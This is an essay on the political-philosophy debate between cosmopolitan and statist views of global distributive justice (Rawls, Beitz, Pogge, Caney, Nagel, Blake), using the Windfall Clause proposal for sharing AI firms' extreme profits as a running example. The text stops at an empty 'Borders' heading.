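# Cosmopolitan and statist views of global justice, and who is owed a share of AI's gains

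## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Global justice is the part of political philosophy that deals with what people owe one another across national borders. Much of it concerns distributive justice, the principles that determine what share of wealth, income and opportunity each person is due. Philosophers disagree about how widely those principles apply. Cosmopolitans, such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, hold that they apply between all people, whatever their state. Statists hold that egalitarian distributive justice applies only between members of the same state, and that foreigners are owed something less. Thomas Nagel's 2005 article "The Problem of Global Justice" presents a stark version of the statist view. Much of the vocabulary on both sides comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) dealt with justice inside a single society.

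### A windfall to divide

Wealth made by artificial intelligence (AI) gives the disagreement a concrete case. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, worried that a handful of firms might end up with most of the gains from advanced AI. They proposed that AI firms sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became extremely large, meaning roughly 1% or more of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. An earlier, shorter paper, also titled *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), argues that firms should sign before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits, because promising part of an unlikely fortune costs little.

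When it was proposed, no technology company came near the threshold. By the 2020 estimate, Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world product, and only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, made more than 0.1%. O'Keefe and colleagues offered their rates only as an illustration. The rates work like income tax bands, so each one applies only to the profit within its band. A firm that crosses the 1% line pays 20 cents on each further dollar and nothing extra on the dollars below, so it has no reason to hold its profits down.

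Their worked example is a firm that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of world product | Rate | Profit in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | none | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

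The firm would pay $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its $5 trillion profit for the year. O'Keefe and colleagues chose that profit figure to make the arithmetic easy and don't claim it is likely.

They call worldwide distribution of the money a sensible default, but they leave open whether every state should receive an equal share, whether shares should be proportional to population, and whether poorer countries should get more or be paid sooner. The choice of recipients makes a large difference to what each person gets. Today about 340 million people live in the United States, a little over 8 billion in the world, and some 800 million in extreme poverty. The payment would be roughly $1,400 each if divided among US residents and $60 each if divided among everyone alive. If divided among people in extreme poverty, it would be roughly $600 each, which is a large part of a year's income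 for them. These amounts are based on a made-up profit for 2060 and present-day populations, so they illustrate the stakes and are not forecasts.

### Justice and humanitarian duty

Suppose someone argues for the last of those divisions, the $600 for each of the poorest. They might mean that these people are in severe need and that the firm can help them at small cost to itself. This appeals to a humanitarian duty to relieve severe need, which we owe to any human being. Or they might mean that part of the money is rightfully theirs, which is a claim of distributive justice.

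The two claims can justify the same payment, but they have different grounds and soon differ in size. A humanitarian duty depends on need, so if $400 is enough to lift a person out of severe poverty, the duty is to provide $400. A claim of distributive justice depends on how much there is to divide and what other people are getting, so it may come to far more than anyone needs. The humanitarian duty ends once the need is met, and the donor can keep the rest of the fortune without doing wrong, but a claim to a fair share still applies the following year, when the firm makes another $5 trillion.

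Laura Valentini argues in *Justice, Charity, and Disaster Relief* that we need to know what justice requires before we can call help charity. Charity means helping with resources to which the giver has a right, and what justice requires determines who has that right. After the Haitian earthquake of 2010, one commentator complained that people were talking about charity when they should have been asking what Haiti was owed. Nobody made the same complaint about the earthquakes in New Zealand and Japan a year later. The same question of ownership applies to the Windfall Clause, whose drafters describe firms as "donating" their profits. The word is accurate if the profits belong to the firm, but if other people have a prior claim on part of them, the firm is paying what it owes when it hands over that part. Valentini also counts as demands of justice only those that a state, or a body like it,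 may legitimately enforce. If sharing AI profits is such a demand, firms could legitimately be made to share them even if they all declined to sign the clause.

A capped claim, one that ends once a set threshold is reached, can be either a humanitarian claim or a claim of justice. Some of the theorists Valentini discusses, including Amartya Sen and Simon Caney, think that people have a right to the means of meeting their basic needs simply because they are human. That right is a claim of justice, even though it ends once people have those means.

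People arguing about global justice also tend to conflate who has a claim, who must meet it, and how much is owed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* (2015) lists assigning responsibility as a separate task for any theory in the field. The separation matters for the AI windfall because someone could believe that every human being has a claim on it and still think that governments, not firms, must satisfy that claim. Someone who thinks only Americans have a claim on an American firm's profits could still hold that the firm must pay. The Windfall Clause specifies who pays and how much, but its drafters left for later the question of who receives the money, which is what cosmopolitans and statists chiefly disagree about.

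### Rawls on justice within one society

Rawls starts from the idea that society is a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. Everyone does better by cooperating than by living alone, but each person also wants a larger share of the proceeds, so they need principles for dividing them. Those principles apply primarily to what he calls the basic structure: the constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, such as competitive markets, private ownership of the means of production, and the family. Together, these institutions shape what people can expect to become and how well they can hope to do, and people are born into them without choosing them.

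To find the principles, he imagines people in an "original position", where they agree on the rules for their society without knowing their own place in it. They do not know their class, talents, strength or even what they want out of life, though they know general facts about psychology and economics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. Each of them is trying to do well for themselves, but nobody can rig the rules in their own favour because none of them knows who they will turn out to be.

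Rawls thinks that people in this position would reject utilitarianism, the view that the best arrangement is the one with the greatest total well-being. It might require some people to accept worse lives so that others could gain more, and any of them might be one of the losers. They would instead choose equal basic rights for all and, for wealth and authority, the difference principle, the rule that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off group.

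Suppose a society has two groups of equal size and can choose between three economic systems. Under the first, each group gets 10. Under the second, one group gets 30 and the other 12. Under the third, they get 50 and 8. The difference principle selects the second because the worst-off do better there than under strict equality. It rejects the third, despite its larger total, because the richer group's extra wealth comes at the poorer group's expense. The principle still applies after the poorer group reaches a decent standard of living. If a new technology makes the society richer, it has to compare the systems again using the new numbers.

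Rawls limited his principles of justice to a single society partly for simplicity. He treated that society, for the time being, as a closed system, and hoped that a sound theory for this case would make the remaining problems easier. He also did not assume that principles for a society's basic structure would suit everything else, such as private associations or the law of nations. When he turned to relations between states, he used the original position a second time, with representatives of states as the parties. They agreed to treat nations as equals, let each people settle its own affairs, keep treaties and fight only under strict limits. Rawls expected "no surprises" in this list, which includes nothing about sharing wealth.

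According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), the difference in treatment at home and abroad immediately troubled many philosophers, because nobody earns their country of birth any more than they earn their class or talents. Beitz and Pogge responded by extending the difference principle to the whole world. In *Do Countries Have Moral Obligations?*, the philosopher Brian Barry pointed out that anyone who dislikes combining justice at home with mere aid abroad has two alternatives. They can redistribute internationally as well, which was Barry's choice, or, like the libertarian Robert Nozick, they can let both rich countries and rich people at home keep what they have. Rawls kept the combination and defended it near the end of his career.

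### The duty of assistance

The defence is in Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999). A people, in his sense, is roughly a nation with its own government, and the parties to the international agreement represent peoples, not individuals. A people is well-ordered if it is liberal or at least "decent". A decent society need not be a democracy, but it respects human rights and consults its members. Representatives of well-ordered peoples would accept eight principles. Most are familiar from international law, and the eighth is a duty to help peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent regime. The difference principle is not one of the eight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the parties do not ask for it because they know that their people has enough to be well-ordered, and they need no more than that.

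Rawls calls societies that need help "burdened societies". They lack the political traditions, the skills and often the material resources to run decent institutions. He holds that well-ordered peoples must assist them until they can manage their own affairs. The duty then ends, even if they are still relatively poor. He compares this with saving for future generations. A society must save until just institutions are secure. It may keep saving after that, but justice no longer requires it. On this account, societies hold the claim to assistance, other societies must meet it, and its size is whatever it takes to get the institutions working. Because the claim is for working institutions, sending $60 to every person on earth would not meet it.

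He also doubts that money is the most important form of help. It is often essential, but it will not by itself repair a political culture. He puts more weight on human rights, and above all on the position of women. His example is the Indian state of Kerala, which gave women political power, education and control of property. Its birth rate fell from 3.0 in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991, while China's, under harsh limits on family size, fell from 2.8 to 2.0.

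This fits his view of why countries are rich or poor. Rawls believes the causes are mainly a people's political culture, its institutions and the industriousness of its members. His examples are Japan, which did well with few resources, and Argentina, which struggled despite having many. He also cites Sen's research on four famines, in which food production fell, but not by enough to cause famine under a government that looked after its people. If he is right, it hardly matters that some countries have more oil or better soil, which removes one reason for redistribution. But this is an empirical claim, and Rawls presents it as a belief and a conjecture. Critics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reply that international rules also affect which countries prosper, and the examples of Japan and Argentina don't rule that out.

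Rawls also argues from a thought experiment. Two liberal or decent countries start with equal wealth and population. One decides to industrialise and save more, while the other prefers a pastoral, leisurely life, and some decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thinks the first clearly should not be taxed to support the second, yet a global egalitarian principle with no stopping point would require payments for as long as the gap lasted. In a second version, the difference comes from population growth. Women have equal rights in both countries, but in one they freely keep to religious and social values that favour larger families, and the other country again ends up twice as rich.

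The example counts against a rule that ignores people's choices, but it counts less against cosmopolitans in general, because it treats a whole country as a single chooser. Many people living in the poorer country decades later were children, or not yet born, when it chose the pastoral life. Some adults may have had no say either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because Rawls's decent peoples need not be democracies. The example also doesn't apply to gaps that nobody's choices produced.

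Rawls also argues from the reasons for objecting to inequality within a country. The poor may suffer hardship, the rich may look down on them, and money may buy political influence and close off opportunities. He thinks these reasons no longer apply between countries once every people has a working liberal or decent government, so the size of the gap does not trouble him in itself. By then the worst hardship is gone, and citizens of a poorer country have no good reason to feel inferior, since their people can decide for itself how much wealth matters. Dealings between peoples must still be fair, and if their joint organisations have unjustified effects on who gets what, he says those effects need correcting.

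Rawls grants that a global principle has understandable appeal given the crippling poverty in the world today. He also allows that an egalitarian principle with a target and a cutoff might turn out much the same as his duty of assistance, differing mostly on practical questions of tax and administration. The real disagreement is about what happens once that duty is met, and he gives a case to isolate it. Two societies are both fully just internally, but the worst-off people in one are poorer than the worst-off people in the other. Suppose a transfer between the two countries would leave both societies just. A cosmopolitan wants the transfer because it would make the poorer group better off, while Rawls is indifferent to it.

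## The case for justice across borders

Philosophers who think, against Rawls, that distributive justice applies across borders have given four main arguments. Charles Beitz gave two, both of which use Rawls's own method to reach conclusions Rawls rejected. Thomas Pogge started the same way, but later argued more simply that rich countries harm poor ones. Simon Caney argues that what people owe each other as a matter of justice doesn't depend on whether they have any dealings with each other.

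### Natural resources

Beitz (1979) makes the first argument in *Political Theory and International Relations*, and he accepts much of Rawls's view. He assumes a world of self-sufficient countries with no significant trade, and he keeps Rawls's second original position, the one for representatives of states. But Beitz thinks these representatives would add a rule about who benefits from oil, coal and good land.

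1. Natural resources are scarce and uneven, and a society needs adequate access to them if its institutions are to work.
2. Nobody deserves the resources under their feet, or has any other natural claim to them that excludes everyone else.
3. The representatives do not know whether their own country has many resources or few.
4. They would therefore agree to share resources, or the wealth that comes from them, so that every society has a fair chance to build just institutions and meet its members' basic needs.

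The second premise needs the most defence. Rawls had said that nobody deserves their talents. An obvious objection is that talents shouldn't be shared out like other goods because they belong too closely to their owners. A pianist's ability is part of who she is, and she doesn't have to justify having it. Beitz allows that this may be a good objection about talents, but he thinks it fails for resources, which lie in the ground until someone takes them. It would be odd to be proud of the diamonds in your back yard the way you might be proud of playing Beethoven's "Appassionata" sonata.

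He leaves the exact shares open. Each person starts with an equal claim to the world's resources, and unequal shares are acceptable if they most benefit the people who get less. The rule might divide resources by population, or it might reward the work of extraction and allow for the needs of different economies. It must also leave something for later generations, because the representatives don't know which generation they belong to. He adds that without such a rule, countries with few resources might go to war for what they need to establish justice at home, and that such wars would not obviously be unjust.

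The most damaging objection is Rawls's belief that resources have little to do with prosperity. If he is right, the representatives have much less reason to insure against lacking them. In a 1999 afterword to the book, Beitz describes the evidence as unsettled. Leaving aside the oil states, developing countries seemed to have fewer resources than industrialised countries had at a similar stage, and tropical countries grew more slowly than temperate ones. But developing countries with plenty of resources grew more slowly than those with few, perhaps because easy exports gave them less reason to build industry.

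He replies that such evidence bears on how to carry out the duty but doesn't show that there is no duty. If a transfer would do no good in a particular country, that is a reason not to make it there, but other countries might still benefit. This is a fair answer to anyone who denies the duty altogether, but it doesn't show that the duty is large. If resources account for only a small part of the gap between rich and poor countries, sharing them may leave most of the gap in place.

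### The world economy

The second argument, which Beitz first published in a 1975 article, is about the real world, where countries are not self-sufficient. Caney (2005) points out in *Justice Beyond Borders* that it is meant to replace the first argument, about resources, which showed that Rawls's framework leads to some sharing even in the world Rawls imagined.

1. Principles of distributive justice apply wherever social activity produces benefits and burdens that would not otherwise exist.
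2. International trade and investment, and the rules that govern them, produce such benefits and burdens across the world.
3. The people in the original position should therefore not know their nationality, just as they do not know their class or talents.
4. If Rawls is right that they would choose the difference principle for one society, they would choose it for the world.

The first premise is looser than Rawls's description of society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. Beitz defends the change with the example of ancient Greece, whose slaves did not cooperate willingly and may have gained nothing. It would be perverse to conclude that their society was exempt from the requirements of justice. He supports the second premise by describing how firms move capital to wherever it earns most, and how institutions set exchange rates, limit tariffs and protect foreign investment.

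In 1975 he had claimed more, drawing on "dependency theory", which holds that economic relations with rich countries seriously harm poor ones. By 1979 he thought this went too far. His argument requires only that the world economy creates gains and losses. Someone must end up with these, and a principle of justice can determine who should. Dropping the stronger claim also removes a circularity, because he can't assume that the present distribution is unjust in order to work out what a just one would be.

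A global difference principle applies to people, and to countries only indirectly. The worst-off group in the world may be spread over dozens of states, including some with many millionaires. The principle would therefore require changes within countries as well as transfers between them.

Brian Barry supported international redistribution on other grounds, but he thought the second premise described the wrong kind of relationship. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he noted that people were trading pots and weapons in prehistoric times, but we would hardly think of the Beaker Folk of ancient Europe as forming a single cooperative enterprise with their trading partners. A buyer and a seller each get what they bargained for, and neither owes the other anything more. Barry thought duties of fair play come from goods that people enjoy collectively, or from arrangements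 like mutual insurance, where people contribute now because they may need help later. He saw little prospect of such a scheme between rich and poor countries, because the rich ones would almost certainly lose by joining.

Beitz has two replies. He never relied on trade alone but also on international institutions, and the Beaker Folk had nothing like the World Bank or an international agreement on tariffs. He also thinks Barry's test would excuse some people from obligations to their fellow citizens. A wealthy citizen in a secure job might expect to lose from a national insurance scheme, but Rawls does not excuse her for that reason and asks what she would accept if she did not know her position. Anyone who thinks this is the right question to ask about fellow citizens has to explain why it should not also be asked about foreigners.

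Much depends on what "cooperation" means, and Christian Barry and Valentini distinguish three senses of it in *Egalitarian challenges to global egalitarianism*. It might mean dealing with one another on fair terms that benefit everyone, but then the demands of equality would not apply to a country run by a small elite for its own profit. It might mean interacting under stable and generally known rules, which people in the world economy already do. Or it might mean jointly producing public goods, such as security and a reliable system of property. Andrea Sangiovanni develops this third sense, arguing that citizens owe each other equality because together they sustain the state that protects them all. This version of Brian Barry's objection is the hardest to answer, because a Bolivian miner whose tin is sold to German industry still does not pay taxes that fund German courts.

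Another objection is that countries take part in the world economy voluntarily. Albania and Cambodia had largely withdrawn from it when Beitz was writing, so perhaps any country that stays has accepted the terms. Beitz replies that a poor country with a single export crop can't afford to leave and is too weak to negotiate better terms.

His 1999 afterword revises the argument, in a way he believes is consistent with his 1983 article *Cosmopolitan ideals and national sentiment*. He no longer thinks the case for global principles depends on how much countries trade or on the details of their shared institutions. In his revised view, the facts about the world economy show only that the principles matter in practice, because institutions exist that we can apply them to and that most people cannot avoid. In a world with little trade and only rudimentary international law, the principles would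 have no practical interest.

The revision makes Brian Barry's objection much weaker, since the case no longer depends on whether trade counts as cooperation. But it also gives up the earlier explanation of why foreigners belong in the original position. They must now belong there because they are free and equal moral persons, which they would be even if nobody traded with them. That is close to Caney's view and faces the same difficulties.

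### Birthplace and harm

Pogge's *Realizing Rawls* (1989) agrees that the world has a basic structure, and puts more emphasis on the accident of birth.

1. If institutions create inequalities that people are born into and cannot escape, those institutions are just only if no feasible alternative would do more for the worst-off.
2. Nationality is an accident of birth, like race, gender and social class.
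3. The global order creates large inequalities between people of different nationalities.
4. The global order is therefore just only if no feasible alternative would do more for the worst-off people in the world.

In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Pogge calls nationality "just one further deep contingency" and finds nothing in Rawls's theory that would justify treating it differently from the others. Statists reply that the first premise is true only within a political society. Tan (2006) explains in *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries* that, on their view, inequality between fellow citizens is a matter of justice because of something they share, and without it the question does not arise. Many statists think this shared feature is subjection to the same coercive laws. Pogge's argument requires statists to explain why nationality is different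 from other contingencies, but it does not show that they cannot do so.

His *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) avoids this dispute. It relies on a negative duty (a duty not to do something) and does not require the reader to accept the difference principle.

1. Everyone has a duty not to take part in imposing unjust rules that impoverish other people.
2. The governments of rich countries, with their citizens' support, impose the present rules of the world economy.
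3. Those rules keep a great many people in severe poverty, which a feasible alternative would largely prevent.
4. Rich countries and their citizens are therefore harming the poor, as well as failing to help them, and they must reform the rules.

Pogge's main examples are two privileges that international practice gives to anyone who controls a country, however they gained control. The resource privilege lets them sell the country's natural resources, and the borrowing privilege lets them take out loans in its name. Suppose a general seizes power in a state with a lot of oil. He can sell the oil abroad, and the buyers will count as its lawful owners. He can also borrow, and the country will still owe the money after he has gone. The money from sales and loans pays for the soldiers who keep him in office, and gives other officers a reason to attempt a coup. Meanwhile, rich countries can buy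 oil from whoever is in charge.

Leif Wenar criticises the same practice on different grounds. He thinks a country's resources belong to its people, so a ruler who sells them without the people's consent is a thief. Beitz would have trouble accepting this, because his argument about resources implies that a Saudi citizen has no better claim to Saudi oil than anyone else has.

Pogge's proposed reforms include new ways of rewarding drug research and a Global Resources Dividend. Under the dividend, each country would keep control of its resources, but when it used or sold them, it would pay part of their value into a fund for the world's poor. He had already argued for a global tax on resources in the 1990s. In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, a paper from that time, he puts aside a single global original position and works with Rawls's separate agreement between societies. In practice the dividend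 would resemble the resource sharing that Beitz proposed, although Pogge later presents it partly as a remedy for harm.

Whether the present rules harm the poor depends on what we compare those rules with. In an invented example, a farmer in a poor country lives on $2 a day. She would have $1 if her country had never had any contact with rich ones, and $4 under the best feasible rules. Mathias Risse thinks the natural comparison is with no contact. Most people in history were desperately poor, so dealings with rich countries may well have made the farmer better off. Alan Patten objects that Pogge builds a moral standard into the comparison. The farmer may deserve the $4, but Patten thinks it is a stretch to say that rich countries cause her poverty by failing to bring about a perfectly just world.

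Pogge replies that he is comparing the present rules with a feasible order that would avoid poverty on this scale, even if that order were not perfectly just. This reply works well against Risse. If a factory owner locks the fire exits and the building burns down, he has harmed his workers, even if they earned more than they would have without the factory. The reply is less effective against Patten, who can ask why the standard should be $4 and not $3. To answer, Pogge needs some account of what the farmer is owed, though a modest one may be enough, because respect for human rights requires much less than the difference principle does.

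Joshua Cohen questions whether better rules would raise the farmer's income to $4. Economists also explain poverty by geography, resources and political culture, and Cohen complains that Pogge considers only whether poor countries or rich countries are responsible for it. If domestic causes matter most, the best feasible rules might raise the farmer's income only to $2.20. Pogge can answer that domestic causes themselves have foreign causes, because the resource privilege rewards corrupt rulers. Beitz similarly doubts that anyone can cleanly separate domestic influences from international ones. Even so, it isn't enough for Pogge to show that the rules do some damage. To show that rich countries are responsible for most severe poverty, he has to show that different rules would prevent most of it, which is as much an economic question as a philosophical one.

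### Justice without shared institutions

A duty not to impose harmful rules does not help people who are poor for other reasons. Caney mentions disease, isolation, a lack of natural resources and oppression by their own government. He does not deny that Pogge's negative duty exists, but he thinks people can have claims of justice on us even if we have done nothing to cause their poverty and share no institutions with them.

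1. If one person is entitled to more than another, the reason must be something like greater need, harder work or greater ability.
2. Belonging to one economic system and not another is no such reason.
3. Two people who are alike in the relevant ways therefore have equal claims, whether or not they belong to the same system.
4. Principles of distributive justice therefore hold between all people, including those who share no institutions.

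Caney imagines two societies that know of each other but have no contact. One is prosperous and the other extremely poor. A person in the prosperous society has the same needs and abilities as a person in the poor one and works equally hard, but has much more. Caney can find no reason why the first person is entitled to more.

He also argues that other cosmopolitans are inconsistent. If it is arbitrary for people's prospects to depend on the country they were born in, it is just as arbitrary for them to depend on the economic system they were born into. These cosmopolitans usually say that institutions matter because they have an enormous effect on people's lives. But outsiders can affect people's lives too, so by the same reasoning they also have duties. Reglitz (2011), in *Global Egalitarianism as a Practice-Independent Ideal*, similarly criticizes theories that tie justice to shared practices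 for neglecting people who take no part in a practice but still suffer its effects.

Michael Blake's example of Atlantis is meant to show that requiring equality between all human beings goes too far. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the whole world has become just, by whatever standard you like, when the island of Atlantis rises from the sea. Each Atlantean owns a few diamonds, which make them much richer than the average person elsewhere. If equality matters between all human beings as such, the Atlanteans must share their diamonds. But it seems strange that a just world should become unjust merely because we have discovered people who are better off than we are. Many philosophers think that equality matters because it protects people from domination and exclusion by those they live with, and the Atlanteans have not dominated or excluded anyone.

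A defender of Caney's view can reply that the discovery did not make the world unjust, since the inequality already existed and nobody could do anything about it until the island appeared. Similarly, an heir who discovers an unknown sister owed her a share of the estate all along. Caney's view also doesn't necessarily require everyone to own the same amount. He has argued that a global principle of equal opportunity is probably better than one of equal resources, so the Atlanteans' duties might depend on how much the diamonds improve their chances in life.

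The two examples also differ in more than one way, so it is hard to know what our reactions to them show. The poor society in Caney's example is destitute, so a humanitarian duty would be enough to explain why its rich neighbour should help. We can test whether equality matters in itself by imagining that the poorer society has good houses, schools and hospitals, and about half the income of the other. The inequality still looks arbitrary, but it is much less obvious that anyone has a duty to remove it.

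The Atlanteans in Blake's example are rich because of diamonds, a natural resource, and Beitz's first argument did not depend on trade or shared institutions. Anyone who accepts that argument has a reason to think the Atlanteans should share, whatever they think of Caney's view. The example would be a cleaner test if the Atlanteans were rich because of their skills.

### Who is owed, and how much

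The arguments differ on who has a claim, how large the claim is, and which facts would defeat it. The two versions of Pogge's argument need separate rows because they support different conclusions.

| Argument | Who has a claim | How much | Facts it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources (Beitz) | Every person, through their society | A share of resource wealth that gives their society a fair chance to be just and meet basic needs | Resources are scarce, uneven and important to a society's success |
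| World economy (Beitz, before the revision) | Everyone in the world economy, above all the worst-off | Whatever the difference principle requires, with no cutoff | The world economy creates gains and losses that would not otherwise exist |
| Birthplace (Pogge, 1989) | Everyone living under the global order, above all the worst-off | The best position that a feasible order could give the worst-off | The global order creates inequalities between nationalities |
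| Harm (Pogge, 2002) | People whom the rules keep in severe poverty | An end to the harmful rules and the poverty they cause | Feasible reforms would prevent much of that poverty |
| Common humanity (Caney) | Every human being | Probably equal opportunities, with no cutoff | None about trade or shared institutions |

Tan distinguishes people who want to limit global inequality itself from those who object to it only when it leaves someone without the basics. Pogge's argument about harm requires only the second position. Once the rules no longer keep anyone in severe poverty, the argument gives no reason to narrow the remaining gap, so a statist could accept it.

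These arguments have different implications for Rawls's case of two just societies, one of which has a poorer worst-off group than the other. Pogge's argument about harm gives no reason for a transfer between them, since nobody in either is destitute. The argument about resources might require a transfer if the gap comes from unequal shares of oil or land, but this is uncertain because both societies already have just institutions and can meet basic needs. The arguments about the world economy and birthplace require a transfer if the two societies belong to the same global order and it would help the worst-off people in that order. On Caney's view, the poorer group could have a claim even if the two societies had never dealt with each other.

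## Nagel's case for limiting distributive justice to the state

Thomas Nagel sees the appeal of Pogge's argument about birthplace. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), he finds it hard to choose between cosmopolitanism and statism, which he calls the "political conception" of justice. He doesn't try to refute the cosmopolitans. He develops the statist view because he thinks it is probably correct, and because he believes most people in rich countries accept it, so it will affect what happens whether or not it is true. He admits that the view is very convenient for them. His case has two parts, one about sovereignty and one about equality.

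### The argument from sovereignty

The first argument comes from the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes.

1. A just society depends on consistent conduct by a great many people, and on institutions that last.
2. Even people who want to act justly need assurance that others will do the same, because a small number of defectors can wreck the arrangement.
3. In a large population, only a sovereign can give that assurance, meaning a central authority that makes the law and has a monopoly of force to back it.
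4. The world has no sovereign.
5. There is therefore no worldwide order that could be just.

Hobbes thought people follow just rules out of self-interest, but Nagel thinks the argument works equally well for people who care about others. A rich woman in a country with no tax system might gladly pay her fair share, but nobody has worked out what it is, and giving her money away on her own would hardly change the distribution of wealth. She can only wish for justice and be ready to support just institutions if they become possible.

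A cosmopolitan could accept all of this. As Nagel points out, global justice would require a global sovereign on either view, though only cosmopolitans need regret that there isn't one. A distinction in Abizadeh's *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion* (2007) shows why the argument can't settle the dispute. An existence condition must be in place before anyone has a claim of justice at all, while an instrumental condition is needed to satisfy claims that already exist. A sick person, for example, needs a hospital to get treatment, but not to have a claim to it. If a sovereign is only an instrumental condition of justice, its absence gives us a reason to create one, or to do what we can with weaker institutions. Nagel needs his second argument to show that there are no claims to satisfy.

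### The argument from equality

1. A state imposes its rules by force on people who mostly did not choose to belong to it.
2. It does so in their name, and expects them to accept and uphold the rules.
3. A state that treats people this way owes them a justification for the arbitrary inequalities its rules produce, such as those due to race, sex, inherited wealth or inborn talent.
4. No institution outside the state imposes rules on people by force and in their name.
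5. Equality is therefore an associative duty, which fellow citizens owe only to each other.

Nagel's second premise, the unusual one, is that citizens are "putative joint authors of the coercively imposed system" as well as its subjects. Someone who voted against a tax still has to pay it, and the government that collects it claims to be acting for her. She may have had no real influence, which is why Nagel says "putative". But the state asks for her cooperation as well as her submission, and Nagel thinks it can't legitimately do so without giving her a reason to accept the system. That reason must cover the legal and economic framework as a whole, but citizens don't have to treat each other equally in every private transaction.

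Nagel doesn't fully explain why acting in people's name matters so much. Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, suggests that the underlying idea is responsibility. When thousands of people buy and sell, some children may end up with far worse prospects than others, although none of the buyers and sellers did anything wrong. If an inequality is unjust only when some agent is responsible for it, this one is unjust only if the buyers and sellers belong to a group that can answer for the overall result. A state is such a group because it makes decisions centrally and can enforce them, but on this account the participants in world trade are not.

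In reply to Pogge, Nagel concedes that citizenship is as arbitrary as class, and he finds it somewhat surprising that one arbitrary fact should limit our objection to other arbitrary facts. But he denies that arbitrariness is enough to make an inequality unjust, even when the inequality has an enormous effect on people's lives. A country's immigration laws can transform the lives of foreigners, but the country doesn't ask them to accept those laws as their own. Nagel also argues that nobody has to enter into the relationship that creates duties of equality. He compares it to marriage and parenthood, which bring serious duties although nobody is obliged to marry or have children.

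### What people still owe to foreigners

Nagel cites figures, already a few years old when he wrote, showing that almost 20% of the world's people lived on less than a dollar a day, while the 15% in high-income economies averaged $75 a day. He thinks these facts are so grim that justice may be a side issue, and that anyone who isn't simply an egoist must agree that the rich should help. This humanitarian duty requires us to rescue people from extreme threats when we can do so without seriously sacrificing our own aims, and he thinks it would not be terribly burdensome if all rich countries did their part. But once even the poorest societies reached a minimum standard of living, foreigners would have no general humanitarian claim to redistribution.

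Everyone also has basic rights that don't depend on citizenship, including freedom from violence and slavery, and freedom of speech and religion. States must not harm outsiders, and they must let other legitimate societies run their own affairs. Within these limits they may bargain for their own advantage. Nagel bases the limits on the rights of individuals, whereas Rawls based them on the equality of peoples. He also thinks we have a secondary duty to protect foreigners from the worst abuses by their own governments. That requires international institutions with money and the power to enforce their decisions, but these institutions would have no duty to make people's shares more equal.

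Nagel expects such institutions to create a problem for his view. Rich countries want more international government to manage trade, security and the environment, but they don't want to owe foreigners what they owe their own citizens. In the past, concentrated power came before legitimacy and justice. The subjects of an absolute king at least had a government from which to demand rights. Nagel therefore concludes that global justice would probably come through global institutions that are effective but at first illegitimate. Once these institutions had real power over people's lives, people could try to make them democratic and fair.

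This is a plausible account of how justice might spread, but it lets rich countries avoid duties of equality by keeping international institutions weak. Nagel accepts that people may try to avoid acquiring such duties, much as they may decide not to have children. A cosmopolitan would say that the poor already have a claim and that the rich are evading it.

### Blake and Sangiovanni

Michael Blake, who used the Atlantis example against Caney's kind of view, reached a similar conclusion in a 2001 article. As Abizadeh explains, Blake starts from autonomy, people's ability to shape their own lives. Coercion threatens autonomy by replacing a person's choice with someone else's. But nobody could make plans without settled rules that a state enforces, so we can't do away with state coercion and must justify it to each person who faces it. Property and contract law affects who ends up with what,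 so the justification must address people who end up with less. According to Blake, the state doesn't coerce foreigners in this way, so it owes them no such justification, though severe poverty abroad still matters. His argument is simpler than Nagel's because it doesn't require the state to act in anyone's name.

Sangiovanni argues that citizens owe each other equality because they sustain the state together, not because it coerces them. In his 2007 article *Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State*, the relevant collective goods are protection from physical attack and a stable system of property. A surgeon can earn a high income partly because other citizens obey the law and pay for the courts, so she owes them a fair return. *Is Coercion a Ground of Distributive Justice?* also rejects coercion as the basis for equality, using the example of an internally just state that loses its police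 force but whose citizens go on paying taxes and obeying the law. It would be strange if they no longer owed each other equality. In *Justice, Authority, and the World Order*, Walton (2009) raises an objection to all theories like Sangiovanni's. Some severely disabled people can't contribute to collective goods, and it is hard to explain on this view why they have any claim to equality.

### Tyrants and colonial rulers

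A. J. Julius, in *Nagel's Atlas* (2006), and Abizadeh both object that Nagel's second premise exempts tyrants from duties of equality. If these duties arise only when a ruler acts in his subjects' name, a tyrant can escape them by ruling by force alone and not pretending to represent anyone. Walton describes a tyrant who keeps his people as serfs and builds monuments to himself while they starve, which few people would deny is unjust.

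Nagel answers a question from the legal scholar Robert Post about colonial rule in a footnote. He thinks colonial governments and military occupations, such as the occupations of Germany and Japan after the Second World War, do owe their subjects justice. They claim political authority, expect people to uphold the law, and present their rule as serving their subjects' interests, so in a broad sense they rule in their subjects' name. Abizadeh notes that one could dispute whether colonial rule was meant to benefit the colonised, but his main point doesn't depend on this. He argues that if acting in people's name is a condition beyond coercing them, some rulers must coerce people without meeting it, and they will be the most tyrannical ones.

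Nagel has a better reply. He believes that everyone has a basic right against violence and slavery, so a tyrant who claims no authority is already doing something terribly wrong. Admitting that he claims no authority doesn't put this right. He must either give up power or rule in a way that he can justify to his subjects, which would require him to treat them as equals. This reply avoids the absurd result, but it changes the role of the second premise. A ruler must now rule in people's name if he is to rule at all, and he commits a greater wrong if he doesn't.

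### Borders

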